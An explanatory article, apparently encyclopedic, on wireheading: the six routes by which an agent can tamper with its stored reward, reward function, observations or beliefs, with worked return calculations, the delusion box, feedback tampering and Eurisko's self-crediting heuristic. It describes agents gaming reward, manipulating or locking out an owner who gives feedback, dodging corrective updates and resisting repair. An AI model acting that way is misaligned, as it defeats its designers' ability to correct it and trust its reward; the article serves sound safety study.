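# Ways an agent can wirehead when it can edit the memory that computes its reward

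## How an agent's reward comes to sit in memory it can edit

In artificial intelligence, wireheading means raising an agent's reward by changing the machinery that computes it, instead of doing the task the reward was meant to encourage. This is possible because reward, in any machine that runs, is a number that code computes and writes into memory. An agent that can change the memory or the code has a second way to get a high score. Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, identify six places where an agent could make such a change, from the stored reward itself back to the agent's observations and beliefs.

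The word "wirehead" goes back to experiments on rats with wires in their brains, which the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner described in 1954. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* recounts that Olds noticed a rat kept returning to the spot where it had received electrical stimulation deep in the brain. When the rat could switch on the current itself, it did so energetically and persistently. Rats will choose such stimulation over food and water, according to *Dopamine and Beyond*. Science fiction of the late 1960s introduced the noun "wirehead" for a person with the same habit.

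### Reward, policy and return

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a score. The learner is called the agent, and everything outside it is the environment. At each time step, the agent takes an action, the state of the environment changes, and the agent receives an observation (whatever its sensors report) and a reward (a single number). The agent generally cannot see the state itself. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose each action, given all its past actions, observations and rewards. The agent learns by improving this policy to get more reward over time.

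Majha and colleagues illustrate their argument with a cleaning agent whose reward rises as it observes less dirt. To add numbers to their example, suppose the robot has a camera trained on ten floor tiles. At every step, its program counts the tiles that look clean, divides by ten, and writes the result into a memory cell, so the reward lies between 0 and 1. People keep walking in with muddy shoes, so the robot averages 0.6 when it cleans without tampering. The cell could hold far larger numbers, because the limit of 1 comes from the counting rule and the hardware doesn't enforce it.

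An agent that cared only about the next reward would never accept a small loss now for a large gain later, so designers have it maximise the return, a sum of rewards over the future. If the agent runs indefinitely, that sum generally grows without limit. The usual remedy, as Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, explains, is to discount: each reward counts for a little less than the one before it. With the common geometric form and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the return is

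G = r_1 + γ·r_2 + γ²·r_3 + …

A steady reward of 0.6 per step has a discounted return of 0.6 / (1 − γ), which is 6 when γ is 0.9. Suppose the robot can instead leave the floor for three steps, earning nothing, to fetch a mop that would raise its average reward to 0.8 from then on. The return from fetching the mop is 0.9³ × 0.8 / 0.1, or about 5.8, so the robot does better to stay where it is. At γ = 0.95, staying returns 12 and fetching the mop returns about 13.7, so the robot does better to fetch it. An agent that gives more weight to the future will give up more reward now for a better stream of reward later. The same reasoning applies when an agent has to spend effort to reach its own memory.

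### Where the textbook puts the reward

Standard theory rules out an agent editing its own reward by a convention that places the reward computation outside the agent. In *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's main textbook, Sutton and Barto (2018) grant that natural and artificial learners presumably compute their rewards inside their own bodies. In the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, they nevertheless count the reward computation as part of the environment, because it defines the task and so must be beyond the agent's power to change at will. The boundary marks the limit of the agent's absolute control, not of its knowledge. A robot may know exactly how its score is computed and still have to clean the floor to raise it.

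Treating the memory cell that holds the reward as part of the environment is a sensible way to set up a problem, but it does not protect the cell in a physical robot. If the robot can write to the cell, the mathematics still works, because the cell is one more thing in the world that the robot's actions affect. But the number in the cell no longer reliably measures how well the robot does its job, and the policy with the highest return may not be one that cleans.

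*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes intended reward, which would encourage the task, from observed reward, the number that reaches the agent. A reinforcement learner maximises observed reward. If two of the ten tiles are clean and the cell holds 1.0, the intended reward is 0.2 and the observed reward is 1.0.

### Agents outside their world and agents inside it

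The convention is an old one in theories of rational action, which tend to picture the agent as acting on the world from outside it. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains this picture with Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. He never has to think about his own brain, because it is not in the game, and he can treat himself as an indivisible thing that stays the same whatever happens on the screen. Demski and Garrabrant call such an agent dualistic. Emmy, like any robot with a memory chip, is instead an embedded agent. She lives in the world she is trying to improve. She is smaller than that world and made of the same sort of parts as everything else in it, and she can think about those parts and alter them. She also lacks clear channels for input and output.

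The best worked-out dualistic agent is AIXI, a mathematical ideal that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI assumes that the environment behaves like some computer program, and it takes every possible program as a hypothesis. A program of ℓ bits begins with a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so a program ten bits longer than another starts with roughly a thousandth of its weight. After each step, AIXI drops the programs whose output contradicts what it has received. It then considers the possible sequences of its own actions and the environment's responses, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward under the remaining programs. No computer could carry this out exactly, but AIXI is useful for showing what optimal behaviour would be for an agent with unlimited computing power and almost no prior knowledge.

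Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a Cartesian dualist, with a fixed policy that nothing in the environment can overwrite. The problem is not limited to reward. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), AIXI's hypotheses cannot include a world with another AIXI in it, because AIXI is more powerful than any environment it considers.

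Several theorists have tried to place AIXI inside its environment. Reflective AIXI uses a special oracle to expand the set of hypotheses to include agents of its own kind. Wyeth and Hutter think well of it, though it still assumes unbounded computation. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went to the other extreme and modeled the agent as just some bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe. Their model seems to capture every problem of embedding, but Wyeth and Hutter doubt that it assumes enough to be a useful theory of intelligence.

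Majha and colleagues take an intermediate approach. They keep AIXI's orderly exchange of actions and observations but let the agent's actions directly change chosen parts of the agent, such as its stored reward. They call an agent dualistic if its actions directly affect only the state of the outside world, and partially embedded if they also directly affect anything else. They define vulnerability to wireheading separately, and that definition is more contestable. This small change to AIXI's setup makes the question of wireheading precise. It also shows that AIXI is immune only in the formal model. A machine running an approximation of AIXI would have a reward channel made of ordinary hardware, and Majha and colleagues, following earlier work by Everitt and Hutter, expect such a machine to modify that channel if it is sufficiently intelligent.

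### Reading a causal diagram

To work out which parts of itself such an agent would have reason to change, Majha and colleagues draw causal influence diagrams. Each node in a diagram stands for something that can vary, such as the robot's action, the state of the floor, the camera image or the reward. An arrow from one node to another means that the first may directly affect the second. (Arrows that point into an action are the exception: they show what the agent knows when it chooses.)

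Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can do so and the event increases the agent's observed reward. In the diagram, a node can be the object of an instrumental goal only if it lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's actions to a reward. The robot's motor warms the room a little, so an arrow runs from the robot's action to the temperature, but if no path leads from the temperature to the reward, the robot has no reason to heat the room. Rain brings in mud and lowers the reward, but the robot cannot affect the rain, so stopping it cannot be an instrumental goal.

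The diagram alone can establish that an instrumental goal is absent, but not that one is present, because a path shows only that reward can depend on a node. Suppose the robot can dim a lamp. The lamp affects the image and the image affects the score, so there is a path from the lamp to the score. But the counting routine may correct for brightness so well that dimming never changes the count. To establish that the robot has an instrumental goal, one needs to know how much reward the change would bring and what the robot would give up to make it.

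The second rule is that if something influences reward only through the agent's later choices, the agent's only reason to influence it is to make it more informative. Suppose the robot keeps a map of where dirt tends to collect, and uses it to decide where to go but not to compute its score. A map altered to look good would send the robot to the wrong tiles, so the robot has no reason to alter it that way. If the score depended directly on the map, the robot could have a reason to falsify it.

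Even a finding that the agent has no incentive to tamper with its reward is only as reliable as the diagram's arrows, which encode its author's assumptions about what can affect what. A designer who forgets that a maintenance port gives the robot write access to its reward cell will leave out an arrow and be wrongly reassured by its absence. The diagram also shows what would increase the agent's reward, whether or not a particular agent is capable of discovering it. The claim that more capable agents are more likely to discover it needs separate evidence.

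### From the floor to the memory cell

For an agent that forms beliefs about its surroundings, the reward computation has four stages:

s_t → o_t → b_t → r_t

The state s_t is the floor as it really is at step t. The camera and its software turn the state into the observation o_t, an image of ten tiles. The robot combines this image with what it has seen and done before into a belief b_t, for instance a probability for each tile that the tile is clean. A scoring routine averages the ten probabilities to get the reward value r_t. If the robot is certain about every tile, the average is simply the fraction of tiles that look clean. In the notation of Majha and colleagues, slightly simplified:

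- o_t is a draw from O_t(s_t), where O_t is the observation function
- b_t = B_t(a_1, o_1, …, a_t, o_t), where B_t is the belief-update function and the a's are past actions
- r_t = R_t(b_t), where R_t is the reward function

The robot is supposed to change the state. Observation, belief and reward each have a value and a rule that produces it, both stored in memory. That gives the robot six places to edit, which Majha and colleagues number outward from the reward.

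| Number | What the agent changes | Symbol | In the cleaning robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reward value | r_t | The number in the reward cell |
| 2 | Reward function | R_t | The routine that scores the tiles |
| 3 | Observation | o_t | The camera image in memory |
| 4 | Observation function | O_t | The software that turns the scene into an image |
| 5 | Belief | b_t | The ten probabilities that a tile is clean |
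| 6 | Belief-update function | B_t | The routine that revises those probabilities |

The odd numbers are values and the even numbers are rules. If the robot writes 1.0 into the reward cell but leaves the scoring routine alone, the routine will overwrite that value with the reward it computes at the next step, unless the robot also cuts the connection between the two. If the robot instead changes the routine to output 1.0, the routine will keep producing that number without further edits.

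The subscript t on the three rules represents the agent's embedding by allowing the rules to change over time. A dualistic model needs only one fixed reward function, written by the designer. In Majha and colleagues' model, the designer supplies starting versions, R_0, O_0 and B_0, and each later version depends on the previous one, the state of the world and the agent's latest action. A reward function that captured the designer's wishes perfectly at the start could therefore be a different function a hundred steps later.

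Not every agent has all six routes. If the cleaning robot's scoring routine reads the camera image directly, so that r_t = R_t(o_t), falsifying its beliefs earns it no extra reward, and neither does falsifying the map of dirt. Other designs store different inputs to the reward. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) gave learning agents in a small simulated maze an action that resets three stored "needs", which the program uses to compute part of their reward.

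## Overwriting the reward value or replacing the reward function

An agent that can write to its reward cell, or to the routine that fills the cell, can raise its reward without changing its camera image or its beliefs. Majha and colleagues classify overwriting the reward value as route 1 and replacing the reward function as route 2. Under either route, the cleaning robot can correctly believe that eight of the ten tiles are filthy while its reward cell holds 1.0.

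### How long an edit lasts

At each step, the scoring routine writes its result into the reward cell, and the learning algorithm then reads the cell and adjusts the policy. To gain from route 1, the robot has to change the number after the routine writes it and before the learning algorithm reads it. The routine overwrites any earlier change, and a later change has no effect on that step's reward. Each well-timed change increases the reward for only one step.

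An altered reward function lasts, because in the model of Majha and colleagues each version depends on the one before it:

R_t = f_R(R_{t−1}, s_t, a_t)

Here f_R is the rule for how the reward function changes from one step to the next. No such equation links one reward value to the next.

If the robot overwrites the reward value (route 1), it has to either repeat the write at every step, which may leave it no time for anything else, or stop the routine from updating the cell, for instance by deleting the instruction that copies the result there. If it replaces the reward function (route 2), it only has to edit the routine once, and after that, cleaning no longer affects the reward.

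In practice the two routes differ little. A small program that writes 1.0 into the cell after every run of the scoring routine works like a new last line of that routine, and a log of the rewards would look the same either way. The difference matters more for repair, because an owner who finds a single false number in the cell only has to wait for the next step, but has to restore the original code to undo a change to the routine or the link.

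### How high the reward can go

As long as the scoring routine is intact, the robot's reward per step can't exceed 1, whether it cleans flawlessly or tricks its camera. Its highest possible return is then 1 / (1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9.

An agent that writes the reward value directly is not bound by that limit. It can set the reward as high as the memory cell allows, which is about 1.8 × 10^308 for a standard 64-bit floating-point number. The simulation by Majha and colleagues uses a smaller value, about 10^16, which is the largest integer considered safe for exact arithmetic in JavaScript.

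The ceiling for route 2 is less clear. Majha and colleagues describe the altered function as mapping every state to the maximum of the reward function, which would be 1 for the cleaning robot. But the mechanism doesn't enforce this limit, since a robot that can rewrite the routine to return 1 can just as easily make it return 1,000. If the agent can rewrite the code freely, route 2 has the same ceiling as route 1.

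The table gives the robot's discounted returns at γ = 0.9, assuming that a write takes one step, replacing the routine takes three steps with no reward, and the robot averages a reward of 0.6 whenever it cleans.

| What the robot does | Return with no limit on the cell | Return with the cell clipped at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cleans as usual | 6 | 6 |
| Leaves the routine intact and gets every tile counted as clean | 10 | 10 |
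| Writes 1,000 once, then cleans | 1,005.4 | 6.4 |
| Writes 1,000 at every step | 10,000 | 10 |
| Replaces the routine with one that always returns 1 | 7.29 | 7.29 |
| Replaces the routine with one that always returns 1,000 | 7,290 | 7.29 |

If the cell's value has no limit, a single write of any number above 4.6 gives the robot a higher return than keeping the floor spotless forever. If one write gives a reward of 10^16, the robot gets a higher return by going 332 steps with no reward and then making that write than by cleaning the whole time, even though γ = 0.9 discounts future rewards steeply.

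Clipping means that any number above a limit counts as the limit. With a limit of 1, direct writing loses its advantage over the routes that leave the reward function intact, since no route can now return more than 10. A one-off write gains the robot only 0.4, and if the robot has to idle for even one step to get to the cell, its return falls to 5.76, which is less than it would have got by cleaning.

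The clip does not close the gap between 0.6 and 1, though. A lasting edit that sets the reward to 1.0 at every step still gives a return of 10, compared with 6 without the edit, and the robot would give up as many as four steps of reward to make it. Because the clip limits each reward and not the total, the difference in return grows with the weight the robot gives to future rewards. At γ = 0.99 the returns are 100 and 60, and the robot would give up as many as 50 steps of reward.

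A clip also has to be stored in memory the robot can't edit. If it is a line in the scoring routine, a robot that can replace the routine can delete that line, and the middle column of the table applies again.

### A function or the contents of an address

So far the robot has counted whatever number turns up in its cell as reward. An agent need not work that way, and the notation of the programming language C++ gives a compact way to write down the alternative. In C++, &R stands for the address in memory where R sits, and *&R for whatever is at that address. An agent could choose its action a according to either of these rules:

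- choose a to maximise R(a)
- choose a to maximise (*&R)(a)

In an ordinary program the two rules give the same result. They can differ if the second rule reads the contents of the address afresh each time and the agent can change those contents. If the robot puts a routine there that returns 1,000 for everything, the second rule scores a filthy floor at 1,000. The first rule still uses the original function, which scores the floor by its share of clean tiles, so the edit achieves nothing under that rule. An agent can follow something like the first rule by judging imagined futures with its current reward function, a design known as current-reward-function optimisation.

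Training may not determine whether an agent that has to learn its goal from rewards learns to maximise the output of the original reward function or of whatever function is stored at that function's memory address. If nobody interferes with the memory during training, the original function is always at that address, so the two rules agree on every example. The agent's behaviour in the first case where they differ then depends on how it happens to generalise.

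Designers could unplug the scoring hardware for a while and hand out the correct rewards manually, to teach the agent that the hardware's output is a fallible report and not the goal itself. But the corrected rewards also have to reach the agent through some channel, and the agent may learn that its goal is to have high numbers arrive through that channel.

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* makes the argument in general form, for an idealised agent that learns about its goal from its observations. People send the agent a large reward to indicate that something in the world satisfies them, and the agent has to work out what that is. It may settle on the wireheading interpretation, that sending the reward was what satisfied them, and no observation can refute this. The result doesn't show that a particular trained system will favour this interpretation, which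 depends on the system's prior assumptions.

The second rule is not always a mistake either. If an engineer wants a high voltage on a wire because the wire powers a device, then the machine's job is to raise the voltage, and the circuit that normally sets it is only one way to do that. Whether a way of raising a number is legitimate or cheating depends on the designer's intentions, not on anything in the memory itself.

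### Reward functions that people mean to change

Everitt and colleagues build the designer's intentions into their model of a modifiable reward function. They write the reward as a fixed formula with adjustable parameters, Θ. The intended parameters, Θ*, are the ones that would reward the right task. The implemented parameters, Θ_t, are the ones in the machine at time t. Observed and intended reward then differ only in their parameters:

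- observed reward: R(s_t; Θ_t)
- intended reward: R(s_t; Θ*)

The cleaning robot's reward can be written in this form as θ_clean times the share of clean tiles plus θ_dirty times the share of dirty tiles. The intended values are θ_clean = 1 and θ_dirty = 0. The robot can wirehead by changing θ_dirty to 1, so that clean and dirty tiles count equally. Since the two shares add up to 1, the observed reward is then 1 on any floor.

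If the robot raises only θ_clean, to 1,000, and leaves θ_dirty at 0, it collects far more reward but still has to clean to get it. An agent that can edit only the parameters is limited to reward functions that the formula can express. Here those include constant functions, which can give the robot the maximum reward whether or not it cleans.

In the model, the implemented parameters at the next step depend on the current ones, the intended ones, the state and the agent's action. This rule covers both the user's corrections and the agent's tampering, and doesn't distinguish between them. Everitt and colleagues distinguish them by adding conditions that specify which combinations of state and action the designers regard as proper. For the robot, the conditions might be that it never opens its own maintenance port and never hides from its owner. Under these conditions, it is maintenance when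 the owner sets θ_dirty back to 0, but tampering when the robot opens the port and sets it to 1.

In this model, a path of arrows runs from the agent's action to the reward function's next parameters and on to the reward, so an ordinary reinforcement learner may have an instrumental goal to tamper. Everitt and colleagues built a small rocks-and-diamonds gridworld on this model, in which the optimal policy for such a learner includes tampering. They say "may" because there is at least one exception: an agent gains nothing by changing an implemented function that already gives every state the maximum reward.

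Two of their examples are at least partly hypothetical. They label the first, which concerns the video game Super Mario, "partially real". Certain sequences of moves can make the game execute arbitrary code, so actions inside a game can affect the program that runs it, but the learning agent that finds such a sequence and uses it to change its own reward is hypothetical. They label the second example, in which a manufacturer updates an agent's reward function, "hypothetical".

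An agent might try to control which updates its reward function receives. Suppose the cleaning robot's routine mistakenly counts a white rug as clean floor. The robot drags a rug over all ten tiles and gets 1.0 at every step, for a return of 10. This is specification gaming, because the routine is working as written. The manufacturer then sends out a corrected routine that would bring the robot back to 0.6 per step and a return of 6. If the robot can foresee this, it has a reason to stay off the network and miss the update. It would have an equally good reason to seek out an update that made reward easier to earn, because it favors whichever function gives it more reward.

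An agent that has made a lasting edit also has a reason to resist repair. Suppose the robot has replaced its reward routine with a constant 1.0, and at each step the manufacturer has a one-in-ten chance of permanently restoring the original. That chance lowers the value of the edit from 10 to about 8.1, so preventing repairs would be worth another 1.9. A robot that has made only a single write lacks this reason, because it has already received the extra reward.

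People sometimes update a reward function continuously instead of patching it occasionally. In online reward modelling, a program learns the reward function from feedback that users give while the agent is at work. One purpose is to stop specification gaming, since users who see the agent exploiting a flaw can give feedback that discourages it. Everitt and colleagues point out that the agent may influence this feedback, which they call feedback tampering. It might prevent the user from giving feedback and continue to exploit the flaw, or manipulate the user into giving feedback that raises its reward without benefiting the user.

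If the robot's owner rates the floor every evening, the robot could lock her out of the room or pester her until she rates a dirty floor as clean. In the equation for R_t given earlier, this influence passes through the state s_t, because the owner is part of the world outside the robot. Protecting the robot's memory would not prevent this, because the robot ends up with a reward function that suits it without needing write access to that memory.

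### Eurisko's self-crediting heuristic

Eurisko, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat conceived in 1976 and developed at Stanford, is an old case of a program that cheated its own scoring system. It looked for useful concepts in fields such as circuit design and war games, and for new heuristics, which are rules of thumb for finding more concepts. Each concept and heuristic had a record with an entry called Worth, a number from 0 to 1,000 that reflected how useful the item had been. Other things being equal, Eurisko tended to run heuristics with a higher Worth.

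One of the first heuristics that Eurisko produced by itself, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat recalls in *EURISKO* (1983) that he and his colleagues were excited and could not at first see why it was so good. When they monitored it, they found that whenever a new conjecture with a high Worth appeared, H59 listed itself as one of the discoverers. According to Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, the heuristic searched the new concepts for those with the highest Worth, entered its name as their creator, and did nothing else useful.

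H59 falsified the record of who had discovered what, and that record raised its Worth. According to both accounts, it did not edit its Worth entry directly, and neither mentions any change to the rule that assigned Worth. Of the six routes, this is closest to editing a stored observation or belief that the reward function reads, rather than route 1, in which a program overwrites its own score. H59's score also stayed within the normal range, just below the maximum of 1,000, as one would expect if the scoring rule was intact.

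Eurisko generated new heuristics, often by modifying old ones, and favoured those with a high Worth. Once this process produced H59, which received credit for other heuristics' work, H59 was bound to do well. Eurisko was not a reinforcement learner that worked out how to maximise a return, and H59 had no plan, so cheating of this kind doesn't require an agent that understands how its reward works.

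The evidence is mostly Lenat's own account. White_Flame, in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, writes that Lenat's programs had few eyewitnesses and that the papers about them avoided technical detail. White_Flame found the source code in a public archive of old Stanford files in late 2023, and another user has since got Eurisko running with almost no changes, so others may now be able to check the story.

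Other parts of Lenat's paper suggest why the cheating involved a false entry and not a new scoring rule. Eurisko could modify the code that controlled it, but the attempts always led to bugs. Lenat compares a large program to a structure in unstable equilibrium, where a random change is likely to produce an error. Adding a name to a list is much safer. Replacing a reward function is therefore probably harder than altering the data around it for a system that changes itself by trial and error, though an agent that understands its own code would not have that difficulty.

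Lenat found such cheating hard to prevent because heuristics with full access to Eurisko's code could tamper with any safeguard written in that code. He settled on a small "meta-level" of protected code that the rest of the system could not modify. In effect, he enforced in software the textbook assumption that an agent cannot control its own scoring. To stop H59, however, the protected code had to control or check the entries that the scoring rule relied on, as well as protect the rule itself.

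## Falsifying the observations that the reward function reads

H59 got its high score by putting a false entry where an intact scoring rule would read it. A learning agent can similarly falsify the sensor data that its reward function reads. Majha and colleagues distinguish two ways to do this. The agent can overwrite the observation in memory (route 3) or change the observation function that produces it (route 4). Everitt and colleagues call both "RF-input tampering", where RF stands for reward function, and *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) uses the same term.

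### The most rewarded image

Suppose the cleaning robot's scoring routine reads the camera image directly, so that r_t = R_t(o_t). Whatever the floor looks like, some image would get the highest possible score:

o_max = the observation o for which R(o) is largest

For the robot, o_max is any image in which all ten tiles look clean. To take route 3, the robot overwrites the camera's latest image with one of these. As with the reward cell, it has to do this at every step or cut the connection that refills the memory. Majha and colleagues imagine the agent cutting the connection.

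In route 4, the robot rewrites the camera software so that O_t(s) = o_max for every state s. A muddy floor, a spotless floor and a dark room then all produce the same picture of ten clean tiles. Like a change to the reward function, this edit lasts.

Majha and colleagues tried both routes in a grid simulation, where an approximation of AIXI searches for a tile that dispenses reward. They added a blue tile that falsifies the agent's observations when the agent steps on it. In one version, the agent then sees itself surrounded by gold wherever it goes, and it wireheaded as they had predicted. In the other, which they present as a similar case, the blue tile changes the observation function so that every location appears to contain gold. Because the tile does all the editing, these runs show that a planner will use a falsified view if one is available, but they don't test whether it could work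 out how to falsify a camera image by itself.

### When the image does not feed the score

If the robot's reward instead depends on the weight of the dust in its bin, and the camera only helps it navigate, a false image of a clean floor would not raise its reward. Majha and colleagues conclude that an agent has no incentive to interfere with its observations when no arrow leads from them to the reward. They also think such designs are rarer than the theory suggests. Textbook models often make reward a function of the true state, but a real machine has to rely on observations of that state. The reading on the dust scale is one such observation, and the robot could raise it by dropping a stone in the bin.

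The robot still steers by the camera image, so the conclusion that it has no incentive to touch the image is too strong. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent that acts on its observations has a reason to keep them informative, just as the robot does with its map of dirt. The robot has a reason to wipe mud off its lens or install better camera software, but not to paint clean tiles over dirty ones in the image. In their discussion, Majha and colleagues similarly imagine an agent that changes its observation function in a way that improves the data it collects.

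Routes 3 and 4 differ in how they affect the robot's information. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, cite the data processing inequality, a result from information theory according to which modifying a signal can never make it more informative. Overwriting an image already in memory can therefore only lose information about the floor, whereas changing how the camera forms images can capture more of the scene or less. So a robot that uses its camera only for steering may well have a reason to change the observation function but has none to falsify the observation.

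If a robot uses the same camera to compute its reward and to steer, falsifying the image could raise its reward but would also make it harder to steer. Whether it falsifies the image depends on what it is trying to maximise and how much it still needs to see.

### The delusion box

In 2011, Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, asked which kinds of agent would choose to deceive themselves if they had full control over their own inputs. They called the means of doing so a delusion box, which stands for any mechanism that lets an agent alter its observations before it receives them. At each step the agent takes an ordinary action in the world and also supplies a program, d_t, for the box to run:

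o_t = d_t(e_t)

Here e_t is what the world sends and o_t is what reaches the agent. At first the box passes everything through unchanged. The agent starts without knowing that part of its action programs a box, but Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough to think the box probably exists.

The four agents compared are all variants of AIXI. They plan in the same way but differ in what they count as success and in how they weight the future.

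| Agent | What it maximises | Does it use the box? | What it does to its observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward that arrives as part of each observation | Yes | Sets the reward part to 1 and can leave the rest alone |
| Goal-seeking | Seeing its goal achieved, the sooner the better | Yes | Substitutes the shortest sequence that counts as success |
| Prediction-seeking | The number of observations it predicts correctly | Yes | Substitutes a sequence that is easy to predict |
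| Knowledge-seeking | How many hypotheses about the world it will have ruled out, by weight, at a set distance in the future | Not consistently | Mostly leaves them alone |

For the reward-seeking agent, let P be the probability it assigns to the box's existence and r̄ the average reward it expects without using the box. If it programs the box to report a reward of 1, it expects at least P per step. If it doesn't, it expects at most P·r̄ + (1 − P), on the generous assumption that it would get full reward in a world with no box. Using the box is therefore better once

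P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

The cleaning robot averages 0.6, so it would use the box by the time it is about 71% sure that the box exists. A better robot that averages 0.9 would need to be about 91% sure. Either robot might switch before it is that sure, because these figures rest on the generous assumption.

The goal-seeking agent will use the box at a much lower P. Ring and Orseau have it halve the value of success for each step of delay. Suppose its goal is to see ten clean tiles, and it can be sure of cleaning them in five steps. One false image from the box would meet the goal in one step. Success four steps sooner is worth 16 times as much to the agent, so it would use the box once P exceeds 2^(1−5), or 1 in 16.

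The prediction-seeking agent makes mistakes whenever the world surprises it. Once it thinks a box probably exists, it can program the box to send the same observation forever and never be wrong again. The knowledge-seeking agent, by contrast, starts with a large set of possible environments and wants its observations to rule out as many of them as possible. The output of a program it wrote itself can confirm that a box exists, but can't rule out anything about the world behind the box. Ring and Orseau make this argument for an ideal version of the agent that already knows its environment, and expect the learning version to behave similarly.

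In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), Hibbard considers the delusion box an exact analogue of the rat experiments for the reward-seeking agent, whose action raises its own reward signal. The other agents have no reward signal, so he treats the box as a natural extension of the idea for them. In his earlier *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), he cautions that Ring and Orseau's formal arguments are not complete proofs.

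According to *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), the result for the knowledge-seeking agent may also depend on the box being unable to generate all observations at random with equal probability. Each environment in Ring and Orseau's model is a deterministic program, so random observations would keep contradicting the agent's hypotheses without telling it anything about the world. Even where the condition holds, the agent's immunity is of limited use to someone who wants a clean floor, because a knowledge-seeking robot would clean only as long as cleaning taught it something.

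Three of the four agents use the delusion box, but only the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to falsify what they observe of the world to do so. The reward-seeking agent receives its reward alongside other information, so it can falsify the reward and still observe the world accurately. Everitt and Hutter's toy experiment has the same structure. Their agent chose among 20 states, each of which combined one of five situations with one of four treatments of the reward: leave it alone, reverse its sign, fix it at −3 or fix it at 3. The reward-maximising agent always chose a state that fixed the reward at 3. The online encyclopaedia entry *delusion box* describes the box as an agent's sabotage of its own source of information, which fits the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents better than the reward-seeking one.

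Being unable to see the world matters more once something in it can harm the agent. In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau let the environment overwrite the agent's code. In a simple case where the reward-seeking agent can falsify its reward and still see everything else, its best policy is the same as that of an agent that aims only to survive. The prediction-seeking agent has to look at the world to avoid danger, but looking leads it to make prediction errors. A goal-seeking agent might find somewhere safe before turning on the delusion box.

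### Fake diamonds

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the conflict between seeing the grid and earning reward with a variant of their rocks-and-diamonds gridworld. The agent sees only the four tiles above and to the right of it. Its reward depends on how many diamonds appear in its most recent view of the goal area. The grid contains one real diamond, which the agent can push into the goal area by stepping up and then right.

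Two special tiles change what the agent sees. Visiting one adds a fake diamond to a tile in the agent's view, and visiting the other adds a fake rock. Everitt and colleagues compare these to pictures taped to the camera lens. The pictures hide whatever is really there, and they move with the agent. If the agent tries to add a fifth picture, all of them vanish. This is closest to route 4 because the pictures alter every later view. However, whether a literal picture in front of a lens counts as wireheading depends on the definition.

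A fake diamond brings reward only if it seems to lie in the goal area. The best plan for tampering is to visit the diamond tile until all four visible tiles show fakes, then walk to the goal area. If the whole view falls on the goal area, the agent gets 4 per step, versus 1 for delivering the real diamond. Suppose the preparations take 12 steps without reward, while honest delivery takes 2. Over an episode of m steps, tampering earns 4(m − 12) and honest delivery earns m − 2, so tampering earns more if the episode lasts at least 16 steps.

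By then the agent can't see where it is going. In an earlier version of the gridworld, with nine visible tiles, Everitt and colleagues note that the agent would do well to scout and memorise the way to the goal area before collecting any fakes. Nothing in the grid moves unless the agent pushes it, so the agent can rely on its memory once it can no longer see.

### The price of a false view

The cleaning robot has to cope with a less obliging world. Once its image always shows ten clean tiles, it no longer needs to find dirt, because dirt no longer affects its reward. But it may still need to avoid the stairs. Suppose a robot with a false image gets 1 at every step, but after each step has a chance p of a fall that ends its reward for good, whereas a robot that can see never falls. The return from the false image is then

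G = 1 / (1 − γ(1 − p))

At γ = 0.9, this beats the 6 that the robot gets from cleaning as long as p is below about 7.4%. At γ = 0.99, cleaning returns 60, and the false image is better only if p is below about 0.7%. A robot that gives more weight to the future loses more from an accident, so it has more reason to keep its observations accurate.

A robot that fakes its camera images loses much less if it can still use the true ones. With write access to its memory, it could copy each image to a spare location before overwriting the original, then steer by the copy while the scoring routine reads the fake. Altered camera software could also send the true image to the steering routine and a fake to the scoring routine. Neither method works if the robot tapes a picture over its only lens, because the camera then captures no true image.

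Some designs give the agent and the reward function different observations from the start. Everitt and colleagues note that this strengthens the agent's overall incentive to tamper, because falsifying the reward function's input no longer impairs what the agent itself sees. Suppose a robot steers by its own camera, while its reward is computed from a ceiling camera's images of the floor. A designer might have installed the ceiling camera so that the robot couldn't falsify its score by editing its own images. The ceiling camera may also be harder to reach, which is a real protection, but a robot that does reach it can hang a photograph of a clean floor in front of it and still see the stairs.

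Everitt and colleagues give one real example with this structure. A simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object instead positioned itself so that it looked to a human judge as though it was holding it. The judge was misled, but the learner's own information about the hand could still have been accurate.

An agent can also falsify observations with very small changes. Researchers have made a neural network classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign by putting pieces of tape on it, though human drivers would still recognise it as a stop sign with a little graffiti. Everitt and colleagues imagine a factory robot that sticks coloured tape around the building until the network that computes its reward classifies all the boxes as being in the right place. The robot can still see where the boxes are if its steering doesn't rely on that network, so loss of sight is a weak safeguard against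 an agent that can fool the reward function selectively.

### Rewarding the whole history

Current-reward-function optimisation doesn't solve this problem by itself. The agent's current reward function gives the maximum reward to a picture of ten clean tiles, so an agent that judges imagined futures by that function will still seek the picture.

Everitt and colleagues consider a reward function that reads everything the agent has done and observed so far, instead of the latest observation alone:

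r_t = R(o_1, a_1, …, o_t, a_t)

Suppose the designers know a deterministic policy that does the task, meaning one that always picks the same action after the same history. They can then write a reward function that gives reward only while the record of the agent's actions matches that policy. In the fake-diamonds gridworld, the function would reward an agent that steps up, steps right and then stops. An agent that heads for the tile with the fakes departs from the policy, so no later picture of a diamond can get it any reward.

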